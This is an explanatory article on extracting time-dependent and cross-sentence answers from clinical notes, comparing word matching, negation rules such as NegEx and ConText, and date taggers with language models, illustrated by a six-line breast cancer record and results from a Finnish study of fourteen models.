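# Language models and rule-based extraction from electronic health records: how reliable the answers are when they depend on time or on several sentences

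## Questions asked of patient records and two ways to answer them

An electronic health record, or record for short, is all the information a health service holds on one patient in digital form. Some of it is coded, including diagnosis codes, prescriptions and laboratory values. The rest is free text in documents such as pathology reports, progress notes and discharge summaries, each of which is called a clinical note. Researchers and hospitals often want a specific value from a note, such as a date, a yes-or-no answer or a tumour size. Getting that value from the text is called extraction.

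There are two main ways to extract answers from patient records. Rule-based extraction follows instructions that people wrote in advance and does not learn from examples. A large language model (here simply a language model) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, which produces an answer from a written instruction and the text supplied with it. Both methods have trouble with questions whose answers depend on when something happened or on statements in different places, such as whether a patient had chemotherapy before surgery or only afterwards.

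### What sits in the free text

Patient records vary greatly in length. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 183 patients who had come for breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. Each record was a table of 26 fields. Some fields held a drug name with start and end dates, while others ran to several pages of narrative. The median length was 1,792 words after the data authority had selected only material relevant to breast cancer. Full hospital records are far longer. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 400 notes per patient in a sample of 68 patients at Stanford Health Care, and 9,319 for the patient with the most.

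Clinicians write so much free text partly because it is quicker than filling in forms and partly because tables have no column for their reasoning. *Multimodal data for predictive medicine* gives the example of a doctor who attributes a patient's low blood pressure to septic shock. That explanation is typically in the notes, even though the pressure itself is recorded in a table. In mental health services, according to *Leveraging administrative health data to advance eating disorders research and care*, the treatments offered and the patient's response are also mostly in notes, and staff do not generally enter the recommended psychotherapies in coded fields.

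The popular figure that 80% of record data is free text comes from business data, as Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*. They instead measured the overlap between notes and coded entries directly, using the records of 1.8 million Dutch general-practice patients. Only 13% of the medical concepts that a term-matching tool found in the notes had a similar coded entry, while 42% of coded entries had a counterpart in the notes. The percentages depend on the tool and on how similar two concepts must be to count as a match, but the imbalance is large.

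Even diagnoses, which coding systems exist to record, are often missing from the codes. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* cites an audit at University College London Hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which coded problem lists contained only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses. Culhane (2025), in *Use of a Novel Natural Language Processing Utility to Extract Structured Data*, checked billing codes for eleven conditions in American intensive-care data. The codes identified 65% of true cases on average, but only 4% for brain death. Culhane's rule-based search of the notes found 98%, though that figure is probably too high. The patient counts match those of patients whose notes contained the search term, so a case described in other words would not have counted as a miss.

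### What different questions demand

The easiest questions to answer are about a value stated once in a note, such as a tumour's grade or the percentage of its cells that carry oestrogen receptors. About half of the 21 questions in the study by Saukkoriipi and colleagues are of this kind.

Finding the name of a disease or symptom in a note does not show that the patient has it. A note may mention pneumonia because the patient has it, because the doctor has ruled it out, or because the patient should come back if it develops. The assertion status of a condition records whether it is present, absent, possible, past, conditional, or a relative's.

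Other questions have a temporal constraint, a condition on when something happened. One of the Finnish questions is whether the patient's first breast cancer was detected in or after 2015. A diagnosis dated 2018 makes the answer "yes" only if the record shows no breast cancer before 2015.

A temporal constraint can be an order of events without a fixed date. Neoadjuvant therapy is drug treatment for cancer given before surgery, and adjuvant therapy is given after it. The same drug at the same dose can be either, so the date of the operation is needed to tell them apart. Such questions also come up in ordinary ward work. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a paper on a language-model search platform named Scout, includes a real prompt asking whether a patient with a nasogastric tube had a clamp trial (a test of how the patient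 manages with the tube closed) before the tube was removed.

Some facts are not stated in any single sentence. A breast cancer is triple-negative if tests for oestrogen receptors, progesterone receptors and the protein HER2 all come back negative, and the three results may be on separate lines or in separate reports. Cross-sentence inference means combining statements from different sentences or notes to reach an answer. Cahoon and colleagues built a test set of 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, and 232 of them require evidence from more than one encounter. The neoadjuvant question is about order, but answering it often requires cross-sentence inference too, because the drug dates are in one field and the operation in another.

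Other test sets group questions in similar ways. *ClinicalBench* (2026) divides 400 questions into nine categories, including negation, family history, sequence and duration. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) has eight question categories, each with a single-note and a multi-note version.

### Rules, from the simplest up

Substring matching checks whether a string of characters occurs anywhere in a text, even inside a longer word. It can catch related words, as when Culhane searches for "delir" to find both "delirium" and "delirious". It can also mislead, since "aspiration" appears in joint aspiration as well as in aspiration pneumonia. Saukkoriipi and colleagues used a very simple form of it as their baseline, a method used to measure how much a more complex one adds. Their program counted how often each permitted answer occurred in the record and chose the most frequent. If "left" occurred five times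 and "right" twice, the program answered that the cancer was on the left.

A regular expression is a pattern that can match many different strings. For example, `\d+ ?mm` matches any whole number followed by "mm", with or without a space, so it finds both "10 mm" and "23mm". It does not find "(mm): 10", the format used for a tumour's diameter in one of the Finnish paper's synthetic pathology reports, so whoever writes the rules has to add a second pattern.

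Term dictionaries group the different names for the same thing. Most draw on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large American thesaurus that links synonyms to a common concept, so that "shortness of breath" and "dyspnea" count as the same finding. *Combining Free Text and Structured Electronic Medical Record Entries* describes a detector of acute respiratory infections that used a specially compiled list of 186 synonyms, variants and common misspellings. The detector flagged a visit if the notes contained terms for at least two different symptoms, not counting any recorded as absent.

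Detecting those denials takes another kind of rule. The best known is NegEx, which Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) introduced in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*. It processes one sentence at a time, after a dictionary has marked the medical terms. If a negation phrase such as "no" or "without" stands before or after a term, with at most five words or terms in between, NegEx labels the term as negated. In "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", the "no" negates both cyanosis and edema. A separate list covers phrases that only look like negations, such as "gram-negative" and "not ruled out".

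*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the idea to whether a condition is recent, historical or hypothetical, and whether it belongs to the patient or to someone else. By default, every condition is affirmed, recent and the patient's. A trigger word changes one of these values for the conditions that follow it, usually up to the end of the sentence, unless a stop word ends its effect sooner. In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", "Mother" assigns the heart failure to a relative, and "patient" ends that effect, so ConText assigns the chest pain to the patient. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* still describes ConText as widely adopted.

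Date taggers find expressions of time and convert them to calendar dates. To convert a relative expression like "2 days before", a tagger must count from another date, and taggers differ in how they choose that date. *Temporal information extraction from mental health records* explains that SUTime counts from the date of the document, so in a note dated 10 March the phrase becomes 8 March. HeidelTime chooses the date by rules that vary with the type of text. A tagger for Chinese notes, described in *Temporal Expression Classification and Normalization From Chinese Narrative Clinical Texts*, can also count from an admission, a discharge or an operation. Taggers make many of their mistakes on relative expressions.

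Working systems combine these layers. The system described in *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system* (Chapman, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) needed 782 rules to decide whether a note diagnosed pneumonia: 307 for terms, 288 for recognising section headings, 178 for context and 9 for special cases. One of the special-case rules determines whether "CAP" means community-acquired pneumonia or a form of medication. Rules like these differ considerably from counting "left" and "right", and a result for one kind of rule is little evidence about the other.

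### Asking a language model

With a language model, the user describes what to look for and relies on the model to recognise it however the notes word it. The prompt of Saukkoriipi and colleagues is typical. It begins with instructions to act as an expert mammography radiologist, rely only on the report, choose the single most accurate option and give no explanation. The record follows, with each field's name before its contents, and then the question, the permitted answers in alphabetical order and an empty slot for the reply. Listing the permitted answers makes scoring easier because the model is less likely to reply with a synonym. The prompt also states that one option is always correct, and small choices like this can matter. The paper describes an instruction to consider only events from 2015 onwards, but the template it prints does not contain one.

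A patient's record can be too long for a language model to take in at once. The limit is the model's context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The Finnish records were between 1,420 and 26,739 tokens long, so most of the models could take in each one whole, but two models specialised for Finnish had a limit of 8,192 tokens. At Stanford, 65 of the 68 patients had more than 50,000 tokens of notes. For 63 of the 508 Stanford questions, the earliest evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back in the notes from the time the question was asked.

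When the record is too long or too expensive to process in full, the model can be given only the latest notes, or only passages selected from the record, which is called retrieval. Cahoon and colleagues tried three versions of retrieval. A keyword retriever ranks passages by the words they share with the question, a dense retriever ranks them by similarity of meaning, and in an agentic set-up the model runs its own searches until it has enough information. Retrieval greatly reduces how much text the model has to process, but the model cannot use a passage that the search missed. A keyword retriever also reintroduces a reliance on word matching.

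The last choice is the decoding method, which turns the model's calculations into words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software can always take the most probable token, a setting known as temperature zero, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Saukkoriipi and colleagues used temperature zero so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. In a second set of runs, the software computed a probability for each permitted answer and picked the highest, which also gave a measure of the model's confidence.

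### Scoring the answers

Answers are scored against a reference that a clinician usually sets, but clinicians miss things too. To test ConText, Chapman and colleagues had a physician with 30 years' experience mark every relevant condition in 90 emergency reports. After comparing his list with the software's, he added 82 conditions he had overlooked, bringing the total to 1,620.

A made-up example illustrates the usual measures. Ten patients have had breast surgery, and the question is whether each had neoadjuvant therapy. One method returns "yes" if the patient's record contains the string "neoadjuvant". The other returns "no" for every patient.

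| Patient | What the notes contain | Reference answer | String search | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Neoadjuvant chemotherapy, then mastectomy" | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | "Good response to neoadjuvant treatment, surgery in May" | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | "No neoadjuvant therapy" | no | yes | no |
| 4 | "Mother had neoadjuvant therapy" | no | yes | no |
| 5 to 10 | No such word, and no drug treatment before surgery | no | no | no |

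Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Both methods get eight out of ten, or 80%, although the string search finds every treated patient and the other method finds none. Precision and recall bring out the difference. Precision is the share of extracted items that are right: the search said "yes" four times and was right twice, so 50%. Recall is the share of true items that the method finds, here two out of two, or 100%. F1 is their harmonic mean,

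$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 67%. Always answering "no" has a recall of zero, and no precision at all, because it never says "yes". If only one patient in a hundred had received the treatment, the same empty method would be 99% accurate.

In the ConText test, only eight of the 1,620 conditions belonged to someone other than the patient. ConText found four of the eight and raised no false alarms, which gave it a recall of 50% but an accuracy of 99.8%. A program that assigned every condition to the patient would have had an accuracy of 99.5%.

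Researchers have compared rules and language models in several ways. Some analyze clinical language closely to find which sentences cause word matching to fail, and why. Others run both methods on the same notes, or use public test sets to compare many models on questions about time and order under equal conditions. In other experiments, researchers alter the input and measure how the answers change. Rewording tests measure consistency, which is whether a question gets the same answer when someone phrases it differently. Some studies also measure calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Finally, clinicians recheck answers marked wrong to separate errors that could change a patient's treatment from harmless slips and faults in the scoring.

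## Why matching words fails when the answer depends on time or on several sentences

Word matching finds strings in a record but doesn't link them to dates or to related strings in other sentences. This causes predictable errors when a question depends on time or on combining facts. An invented six-line record can show most of these errors, but not how often they occur in real notes.

### Six lines and two questions

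| Line | Date | Field | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 May 2012 | Pathology | Left breast: ductal carcinoma, 18 mm. |
| 2 | 4 June 2012 | Surgery | Left mastectomy. |
| 3 | 20 February 2019 | Pathology | Right breast: ductal carcinoma, 31 mm. |
| 4 | 11 March 2019 | Drugs | Docetaxel started. |
| 5 | 15 July 2019 | Surgery | Right mastectomy. |
| 6 | 9 September 2021 | Follow-up | Left breast cancer 2012, left mastectomy. No neoadjuvant therapy in 2012. |

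The patient had cancer in the left breast in 2012 and a new cancer in the right breast in 2019. Suppose a researcher wants to know which side the cancer has affected since 2015, and whether the patient has had neoadjuvant therapy (treatment before surgery) since then. A careful reader of the six lines will answer "right" and "yes". The second answer is "yes" because the patient started docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, four months before the 2019 operation.

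The counting baseline of Saukkoriipi and colleagues, which ignores capitals, gets both questions wrong.

| Question | Counts | Answer by counting | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side affected since 2015 | left 4, right 2, bilateral 0 | left | right |
| Neoadjuvant therapy since 2015 | yes 0, no 3 | no | yes |

Word matching selects "left" because the doctor mentioned the old cancer again in 2021. Of the three matches for "no", only one is the word itself, and the other two are letters inside "carcinoma".

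The program doesn't use the question in its calculation. Asked which side the cancer affected *before* 2015, it would also answer "left", this time correctly. If two questions have the same permitted answers but different correct ones, counting must get at least one of them wrong. Six of the 21 questions in the Finnish study, on subjects from metastasis to hormone treatment after surgery, allow only "yes", "no" and "unknown", so counting gives a patient the same answer to whichever of the six apply.

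Discarding the lines dated before 2015 doesn't solve the problem, because a note can describe events that happened years before it was written. Line 6, for example, was written in 2021 about events in 2012, so the filter keeps it. In the remaining lines, 3 to 6, "left" and "right" occur twice each, and "no" still outnumbers "yes" two to zero.

A program that gets both answers right has to work with events. For the side, it keeps the cancers diagnosed in 2015 or later, which leaves only the right breast. For the treatment, it checks whether, for a cancer diagnosed since 2015,

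$$t_{\text{diagnosis}} \le t_{\text{drug}} < t_{\text{surgery}}.$$

The three dates are 20 February, 11 March and 15 July 2019, so the condition holds and the answer is "yes". Comparing the dates is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in working out from the text which three dates belong to the same cancer.

### Letters and digits that match by accident

The false match on the "no" in "carcinoma" is easy to fix. In a regular expression, `\bno\b` matches "no" only as a whole word, which removes two of the three hits. Similar false matches are common with short answers. For example, "Tis", the code for a cancer that has not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, is also the beginning of "tissue".

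Some permitted answers are also part of longer ones. The Finnish list of tumour stages includes T1, T1c and ypT1c. Every occurrence of "ypT1c" is also an occurrence of "T1c" and "T1", so the longest answer can never have a higher count than the shorter ones. Whole-word matching also solves this problem, as does preferring the longest match.

Matching is even less reliable for numbers, because records are full of dates. The Finnish study allowed any whole number from 1 to 100 as a tumour diameter. In the six-line record, including its dates, "1" and "2" occur fourteen times each, while "31", the correct diameter for the 2019 tumour, occurs once. The pattern `\d+ ?mm` excludes the dates and returns 18 and 31. Both are real tumour diameters, so choosing between them again depends on time.

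A search can match a whole, correctly spelled word that has a different meaning from the one intended. A count of the word "left" includes both a heart scan that mentions the left ventricle and a note that the patient left the clinic at noon. In the NegEx test, Chapman and colleagues found seven errors on the word "hepatitis", all from the names of tests and vaccines, as in "She received a Hepatitis vaccine". The physicians who set the reference answers took hepatitis to be absent in such sentences, but the sentences contained no negation phrase for NegEx to detect. Adding these names to the dictionary would help, because the program always matched the longest term in its dictionary and would have matched "hepatitis vaccine" instead of "hepatitis".

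### Negation, relatives and things that have not happened

A program that searches for the word "neoadjuvant", instead of counting "yes" and "no", finds it in line 6 and returns "yes". This answer is correct only by chance, because line 6 says that the patient had no neoadjuvant therapy in 2012. Adding NegEx makes the answer wrong. NegEx correctly labels the therapy as negated because "No" stands directly before "neoadjuvant therapy", so the program now returns "no". It still cannot limit the negation to 2012 or recognise that docetaxel in March 2019 was neoadjuvant therapy.

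Negation rules also make mistakes, many of them about scope, meaning which words a term like "no" applies to. On 1,235 mentions of findings and diseases in hospital discharge summaries, NegEx had a recall of 78% for absent conditions and a precision of 84%. The cruder program it replaced, which negated everything up to the end of the sentence, had a recall of 88% and a precision of 68%. NegEx's five-word limit prevented many false negations but missed the later items in long lists, where one "no" may apply to eight symptoms.

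Stop words handle some of these cases better than a fixed limit. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* gives the example "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists". The Dutch system ends the negation at "but", whereas the 2001 version of NegEx, which had no stop words, would have negated the pneumonia too. *ContextD*, a Dutch version of ConText, has separate lists for phrases that negate what follows, such as "no signs of", and phrases that negate what comes before, such as "ruled out".

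Adding more words to a rule does not fix every error. NegEx was right only 58% of the time when the trigger was "not". "We did not treat the infection" and "We did not detect an infection" have the same grammatical structure, but the patient has an infection only in the first. To tell them apart, a rule would need a list of verbs and what each one implies. NegEx was also wrong all 16 times the trigger was "versus", because "pneumonia versus bronchitis" expresses doubt between two diagnoses and denies neither. Removing "versus" from the triggers would have raised NegEx's precision to 89%.

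A single sentence can contain several kinds of assertion. In an example from *ClinicalBench*, a patient denies chest pain, a sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin "if lipids remain elevated". NegEx strips out the commas. Only three items (chest pain, "sister" and "had") separate "denies" from the heart attack, so the heart attack falls within the five-word limit and NegEx marks it as absent. ConText makes the same mistake because the sentence contains no word that it treats as ending a negation. ConText also treats "if" as a sign of something hypothetical, although "remain" implies that the patient's lipids are high now.

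A rule writer could make "sister" and "mother" end a negation. That would fix this sentence but cause errors in others, such as "Patient denies that her mother had breast cancer". Chapman and colleagues found a real error of this kind when testing ConText. A patient was to return if she had chest discomfort "which was discussed with her", shortness of breath or swelling. ConText took "her" as a sign that the text had returned to the patient's present state, so it stopped treating the rest of the list as hypothetical.

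Treatment plans cause similar trouble. Suppose a note says "Consider neoadjuvant therapy if the tumour exceeds 20 mm". In ConText, "if" affects only the words after it, so the therapy, which comes before it, keeps its default labels and counts as something the patient has had. Adding "consider" to the list of triggers fixes this case, but "The tumour board favoured neoadjuvant therapy" needs another entry. If the patient refused the therapy, the refusal may be in a different note.

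### What ignoring assertion status costs

*ClinicalBench* gives a simple formula for the damage when a method ignores assertion status altogether. Let *f* be the share of a concept's mentions with any status other than "present". A method that treats every mention as present labels the present ones correctly and all the others incorrectly. The share it gets right is therefore

$$1 - f.$$

Suppose a patient's notes mention pneumonia ten times: six times as "no pneumonia", once as "possible pneumonia" and three times as a diagnosis. Then *f* is 0.7, and a method that takes every mention to mean the patient has pneumonia matches the notes for 30% of the mentions. In the six-line record, the only mention of neoadjuvant therapy is a denial, so *f* is 1 and the method matches the notes for none of the mentions.

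In the ConText test, 773 of 1,620 mentions of conditions in emergency reports were negated, so *f* was at least 0.48 and the method could reach at most 52%. Another 95 mentions were historical, 40 were hypothetical and 8 were about someone else. If no mention fell into more than one of these groups, *f* would be 0.57 and the limit 43%. These figures pool 55 respiratory and related conditions, and those for a single condition could be much higher or lower.

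The formula 1 − *f* gives the correct ceiling only for methods that assume presence, such as plain word search. For a method that gives every mention of a concept the same label, the ceiling is the share of whichever label is most common. *ClinicalBench* applies 1 − *f* to any method without assertion labels, arguing that such a method must use a single label and that "present" is the most common one. In the pneumonia example, the most common label is "absent". A program that labelled all ten mentions "absent" would be right six times, twice as often as one that labelled them all "present".

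The same paper also measures the loss as entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of labels is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of mentions with label *i*. Treating everything as present reduces *H* to zero, and the paper takes the drop as the information lost. It states that the loss is above zero whenever any mention is not "present". The six-line record is a counterexample: its one mention of neoadjuvant therapy is "absent", a set with a single label has zero entropy from the start, and the measured loss is zero although the only label is wrong. The 1 − *f* formula is the more useful of the two.

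The formula still describes mentions, but people ask about patients. If someone asks whether the patient with ten mentions ever had pneumonia, a plain search correctly returns "yes", even though it mislabels seven of the mentions. The answer can also be wrong when every label is right, as with "no neoadjuvant therapy in 2012", because assertion status does not include a date.

ConText's label for time is coarse. A condition counts as "historical" if it began at least 14 days before the visit, and otherwise as "recent", which is the default. Chapman and colleagues list no trigger for "historical" that matches a bare year, so "Left breast cancer 2012" in a note from 2021 would keep the default label. A better trigger list would mark it as historical, but in September 2021 the 2019 cancer is historical too, so the label cannot separate events before 2015 from later ones.

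### Dates that depend on other dates

Separating them requires actual dates, which a date tagger can supply. The "2012" in line 6 is easy to tag. For "Left mastectomy in two weeks" in a note dated 21 May 2012, the tagger correctly gives 4 June 2012 if it counts from the date of the note.

Suppose a discharge letter dated 20 July 2019 says "Docetaxel ended on 1 July. Mastectomy two weeks later." The mastectomy was on 15 July, because "later" means later than the event in the previous sentence. Counting from the letter's date would wrongly give 3 August. A rule can count "in two weeks" from the date of the note and "two weeks later" from the last date mentioned, but this fails if another date, such as a scan date, comes in between.

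People also express time in ways that no list fully covers. ConText had a pattern for "last 3 weeks" that required a digit, so it missed "the last couple of weeks". Its patterns did not allow for times of day either, so it gave the label "historical" to chest pressure that had woken a patient at about 2:45. The word "history" can refer to years, as in a history of chronic lung disease, or to a few days, as in "No history of nasal congestion". Rule writers keep extending the patterns. *Streamlining Temporal Information Extraction*, by Hu, Chapman and colleagues, presents a rule-based package for medspaCy, a toolkit for clinical text, that also handles some implicit expressions of time.

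After finding a date, a system still has to work out what happened on it. The usual shortcut is to attach an event to the nearest date in the sentence. In "Left breast cancer 2012, right 2019, no neoadjuvant therapy for the former", the date nearest to the denied therapy is 2019, but "the former" is the 2012 cancer. The shortcut therefore records that the patient had no neoadjuvant therapy for the 2019 cancer, although the patient did receive it for that cancer.

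### An order that no word states

No line in the record states that docetaxel came before surgery. The drug appears in line 4 and the operation in line 5, and the word "neoadjuvant" appears only where it does not apply. A word search cannot find the order, because working it out requires comparing two dates.

Pathologists put "yp" before a tumour stage when they examine tissue removed after neoadjuvant therapy, and the Finnish study's definitions accept "ypT" or "ypN" as evidence of that therapy. A rule that looks for these codes is easy to run and probably quite precise, but it finds nothing if the pathologist left out the prefix or if the report of the operation is at another hospital.

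Otherwise the program needs a list of cancer drugs, a list of operations and a comparison of dates. A careless comparison can misclassify a drug. Suppose the patient had taken tamoxifen, a hormone drug, from the summer of 2012 until 2017 as adjuvant therapy, to prevent the left-sided cancer from returning. Some of that treatment was after 2015 and all of it was before the operation of July 2019, so a rule that requires only "a cancer drug before surgery, since 2015" would count it as neoadjuvant. Requiring the drug to start after the diagnosis of the right-sided cancer would exclude it.

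The rule must also check the site of each operation, because the surgery field in the Finnish records includes minor diagnostic procedures and operations on other parts of the body, such as the spine. If a patient has breast surgery, then chemotherapy, then a back operation, the chemotherapy comes before a recorded operation but is still adjuvant. These checks are possible when the drug and the operation are both in dated tables, as they are in lines 4 and 5. If either is only in a narrative, the rule depends on the date tagger again and has all its weaknesses.

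Software can also infer the order of events when the notes don't state it. TimeML, the standard scheme for marking time in text, records relations such as BEFORE and AFTER between events. If surgery came after docetaxel and docetaxel came after the biopsy, surgery came after the biopsy, even if no note compares the two. These inferences are reliable only if the recorded relations are correct, and people often disagree about those relations. Modersohn and Hahn (2026), in *Temporal Annotation of German Clinical Language in Real and Synthetic Clinical Documents*, had medical students mark times, events and their relations in German notes. Agreement between the students, measured by F1, was 0.9 for times and events, but for relations it was 0.57 in synthetic notes and 0.41 in real ones. With so little agreement among people with clinical training, any set of reference answers about order will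 contain some arbitrary choices.

### References that cross a full stop

NegEx ignores neighbouring sentences, so it can miss a negation when a doctor names a disease in one sentence and denies it in the next as "it" or "the finding". Chapman and colleagues knew this, but judged that resolving such references would take substantial extra processing and that single sentences were good enough for most negations. That is plausible for negations, since doctors tend to put the denial and the finding in the same sentence, as in "no fever", but less so for treatment histories.

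Suppose the 2021 note had read, "Cancer of the left breast in 2012 and of the right in 2019. Neoadjuvant therapy only for the latter." The note contains every fact needed for both questions, but the treatment is in a different sentence from the cancers, their sides and their dates. A rule limited to one sentence can extract only that the patient had neoadjuvant therapy, not when or for which cancer. Another rule could treat "the latter" as the last item in the previous sentence, but "the second one", "that tumour" and "this time" would each need a rule too, and "it" can refer to almost anything.

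Simple rules reach across sentences only through section headings. ConText marks everything in a section headed "Past Medical History" as historical. If line 6 were in such a section, its cancer would at least lose the label "recent". The 2007 version recognised only that heading. Even if it recognised more, each heading would still give everything in its section the same label. By 2021, the cancers of 2012 and 2019 could both be under "Past Medical History", and both would be labelled historical.

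Rules can also combine facts from different sentences if someone has defined the combination in advance. A program can work out that a cancer is triple-negative from the three separate test results, even if no note uses the phrase. The HER2 result may depend on two tests. Under the Finnish study's definitions, a tissue stain graded 0 or 1+ is negative and 3+ is positive, but 2+ is negative only if a separate gene test, which may be in a later report, is also negative. The program must then check that all the results belong to the same tumour, which is the problem of reference again if the patient has two cancers.

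One way to keep facts together is to fill in a form for each cancer, with slots for its type, its site and who had it. *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients from free-text clinical reports* describes a version of ConText adapted for this by adding lists of cancer terms, family members and parts of the body. Such a form could keep "left" attached to 2012 and "right" to 2019, provided the rules put each word in the correct form. The rules processed one sentence at a time, so they would still fail to resolve a reference like "the latter" when it pointed to an earlier sentence.

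### Copied text

Copied text makes the number of times a record mentions something a less reliable guide to whether it is true or important. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined all 104 million notes written at Penn Medicine, an American hospital group, from 2015 to 2020. They counted words as duplicate if they were part of a ten-word sequence that had already appeared in that patient's notes. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicate. The share rose from 33% in notes from 2015 to 54% in notes from 2020.

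Some of the duplicate text comes from shared templates. The method misses text that a doctor copied and then reworded, so the true amount of repeated information is probably higher. Slightly more than half of the duplicate text came from the same author's earlier writing. Doctors have a sensible reason to copy, since each visit needs a new note and copying keeps important facts where the next doctor will see them.

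Suppose doctors paste line 6 of the six-line record into three more follow-up notes. "Left" now occurs ten times and "right" still twice. If we remove everything before 2015, the earlier tie becomes eight to two in favour of the wrong side, although the patient's condition has not changed. The 2012 cancer is mentioned more often simply because it is older and there have been more chances to include it in a summary.

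Removing duplicates with the same ten-word window undoes this, because all eleven words of line 6 would match, but it only restores the tie and doesn't give the right answer. It can also miss a copy with a small edit, because inserting "no recurrence" in the middle of the sentence leaves no run of ten matching words, and the whole line then counts as new. Removing a repeated statement can also discard useful information, since a doctor who repeats "still on tamoxifen" a year later may have checked that it is still true.

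Clinicians often copy text from earlier notes without checking that it is still true. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) studied notes from an American intensive-care unit, where half the text in notes by doctors in training was copied. One reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with test results, drug records and orders, and found 521 errors, 58 of them outdated statements. One note still included "improved today and stopping dobutamine" (a drug that strengthens the heartbeat) after the patient had worsened and the doctors had restarted the drug. Notes with more copied text tended to have more outdated statements, though the correlation was weak (0.22).

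The word "today" in that note can mislead date taggers. A tagger that counts from the date of the note will give the copied sentence a new date each time someone pastes it. "Left mastectomy in two weeks", written on 21 May 2012, correctly gives 4 June 2012, but gives 23 September 2021 when pasted into the note of 9 September 2021. Even a program that compares dates correctly will then find a left-sided operation since 2015 and may report the wrong side.

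Repetition in a report can sometimes limit the harm from a rule's mistakes. In a further test on 30 emergency reports, ConText caused 22 of the 51 final errors made by the larger system around it, but the system's overall agreement with a physician was still high. Chapman and colleagues suggested that because reports repeat information, a mistake on one mention may do little damage when other mentions are read correctly. This works if the mentions are separate observations in different words. If a sentence has been copied and pasted, a rule that misreads one copy will usually misread the others, because the words are the same.

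## Counting answer words against fourteen language models: the Finnish breast cancer study

Saukkoriipi and colleagues put the same questions about the same patient records to a word-counting program and 14 language models. The program answered 45.4% correctly and the best model 95.3%. They take the difference as a sign that many answers need "contextual interpretation beyond simple lexical matching". The six-line record is good evidence for that, but the size of the gap is much weaker evidence, because most of the program's shortfall seems to have simpler causes than time limits or facts spread over several sentences.

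### The records, the questions and the models

The 183 patients were from Pirkanmaa, the region around the Finnish city of Tampere. Some had current or past breast cancer, and others had only a suspicious finding or a clear screening result. The records covered 2 to 62 years of a patient's life, with a median of 14, so many of them began well before 2015.

A breast cancer oncologist read each record and answered up to 21 questions about it. Only events in or after 2015 counted, which kept the answers comparable when a patient had had more than one cancer. For the year of the first breast cancer, however, the oncologist looked for the earliest diagnosis of any date. The researchers left older entries in the records because a reader often needs them to interpret later ones.

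The oncologist skipped questions that did not apply to a patient, such as tumour size for someone without cancer. The researchers dropped every question that the oncologist answered differently on a second reading, and set aside 21 more for developing the prompt. That left 1,664 questions with reference answers. The two questions about the first cancer cover 168 and 176 patients and make up a fifth of the total. The other 19 cover between 45 and 85 patients each. The neoadjuvant question covers 75 patients, so one patient changes the score by 1.3 percentage points.

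A hospital can download all the models and run them on its own computers, so no patient data has to leave the building. They have 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The researchers chose 16 models, but two needed more than the 160 GB of graphics memory available. The remaining 14 include general-purpose models, three DeepSeek models that write out their reasoning before they answer, two models adapted to medicine and two adapted to Finnish. All date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

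### Scores overall and by question

The top four models scored close together: Llama-3.1-70B (2024) with 95.3%, Qwen3-30B (2025) with 95.1%, Llama-3.3-70B (2024) with 94.9% and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B (2025) with 94.8%. To check whether such differences could be due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 35 questions that Qwen3-30B got wrong, and Qwen3-30B was right on 31 that Llama-3.1-70B got wrong, which is about what chance would produce. Compared with Gemma-3-27B (2025), which scored 92.7%, Llama-3.1-70B was ahead by 70 such questions to 27, too large a difference to be due to chance.

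Qwen3-30B reached that level with less than half the memory of the 70-billion models and never took more than nine seconds to answer. The small models' scores varied far more. Qwen3-4B scored 91.1%, Llama-3.1-8B 79.9% and Gemma-3-4B 72.6%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 50.4%, barely better than counting words. Medical training made little difference. MedGemma-27B scored 92.1%, slightly below the general Gemma model of the same size.

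The overall scores don't show the large differences between questions. The table covers 16 of the 21 questions and gives scores for Llama-3.3-70B, as an example of a strong model, and the average over all 14 models.

| Question | Patients | Word counting (%) | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | Average of 14 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of first breast cancer | 168 | 48.2 | 96.4 | 88.8 |
| First breast cancer in or after 2015 | 176 | 53.4 | 98.9 | 85.5 |
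| Side | 82 | 67.1 | 100 | 93.7 |
| Invasive or still confined to the ducts | 85 | 15.3 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Subtype of invasive cancer | 71 | 85.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| Neoadjuvant therapy | 75 | 4.0 | 89.3 | 62.8 |
| Largest tumour diameter | 62 | 4.8 | 79.0 | 75.6 |
| N classification (spread to lymph nodes) | 78 | 83.3 | 93.6 | 88.9 |
| Affected lymph nodes out of those removed | 71 | 90.1 | 95.8 | 79.6 |
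| Distant metastasis | 78 | 0.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| Ki-67 (share of dividing cells) | 51 | 3.9 | 96.1 | 88.3 |
| Triple-negative | 72 | 16.7 | 100 | 85.5 |
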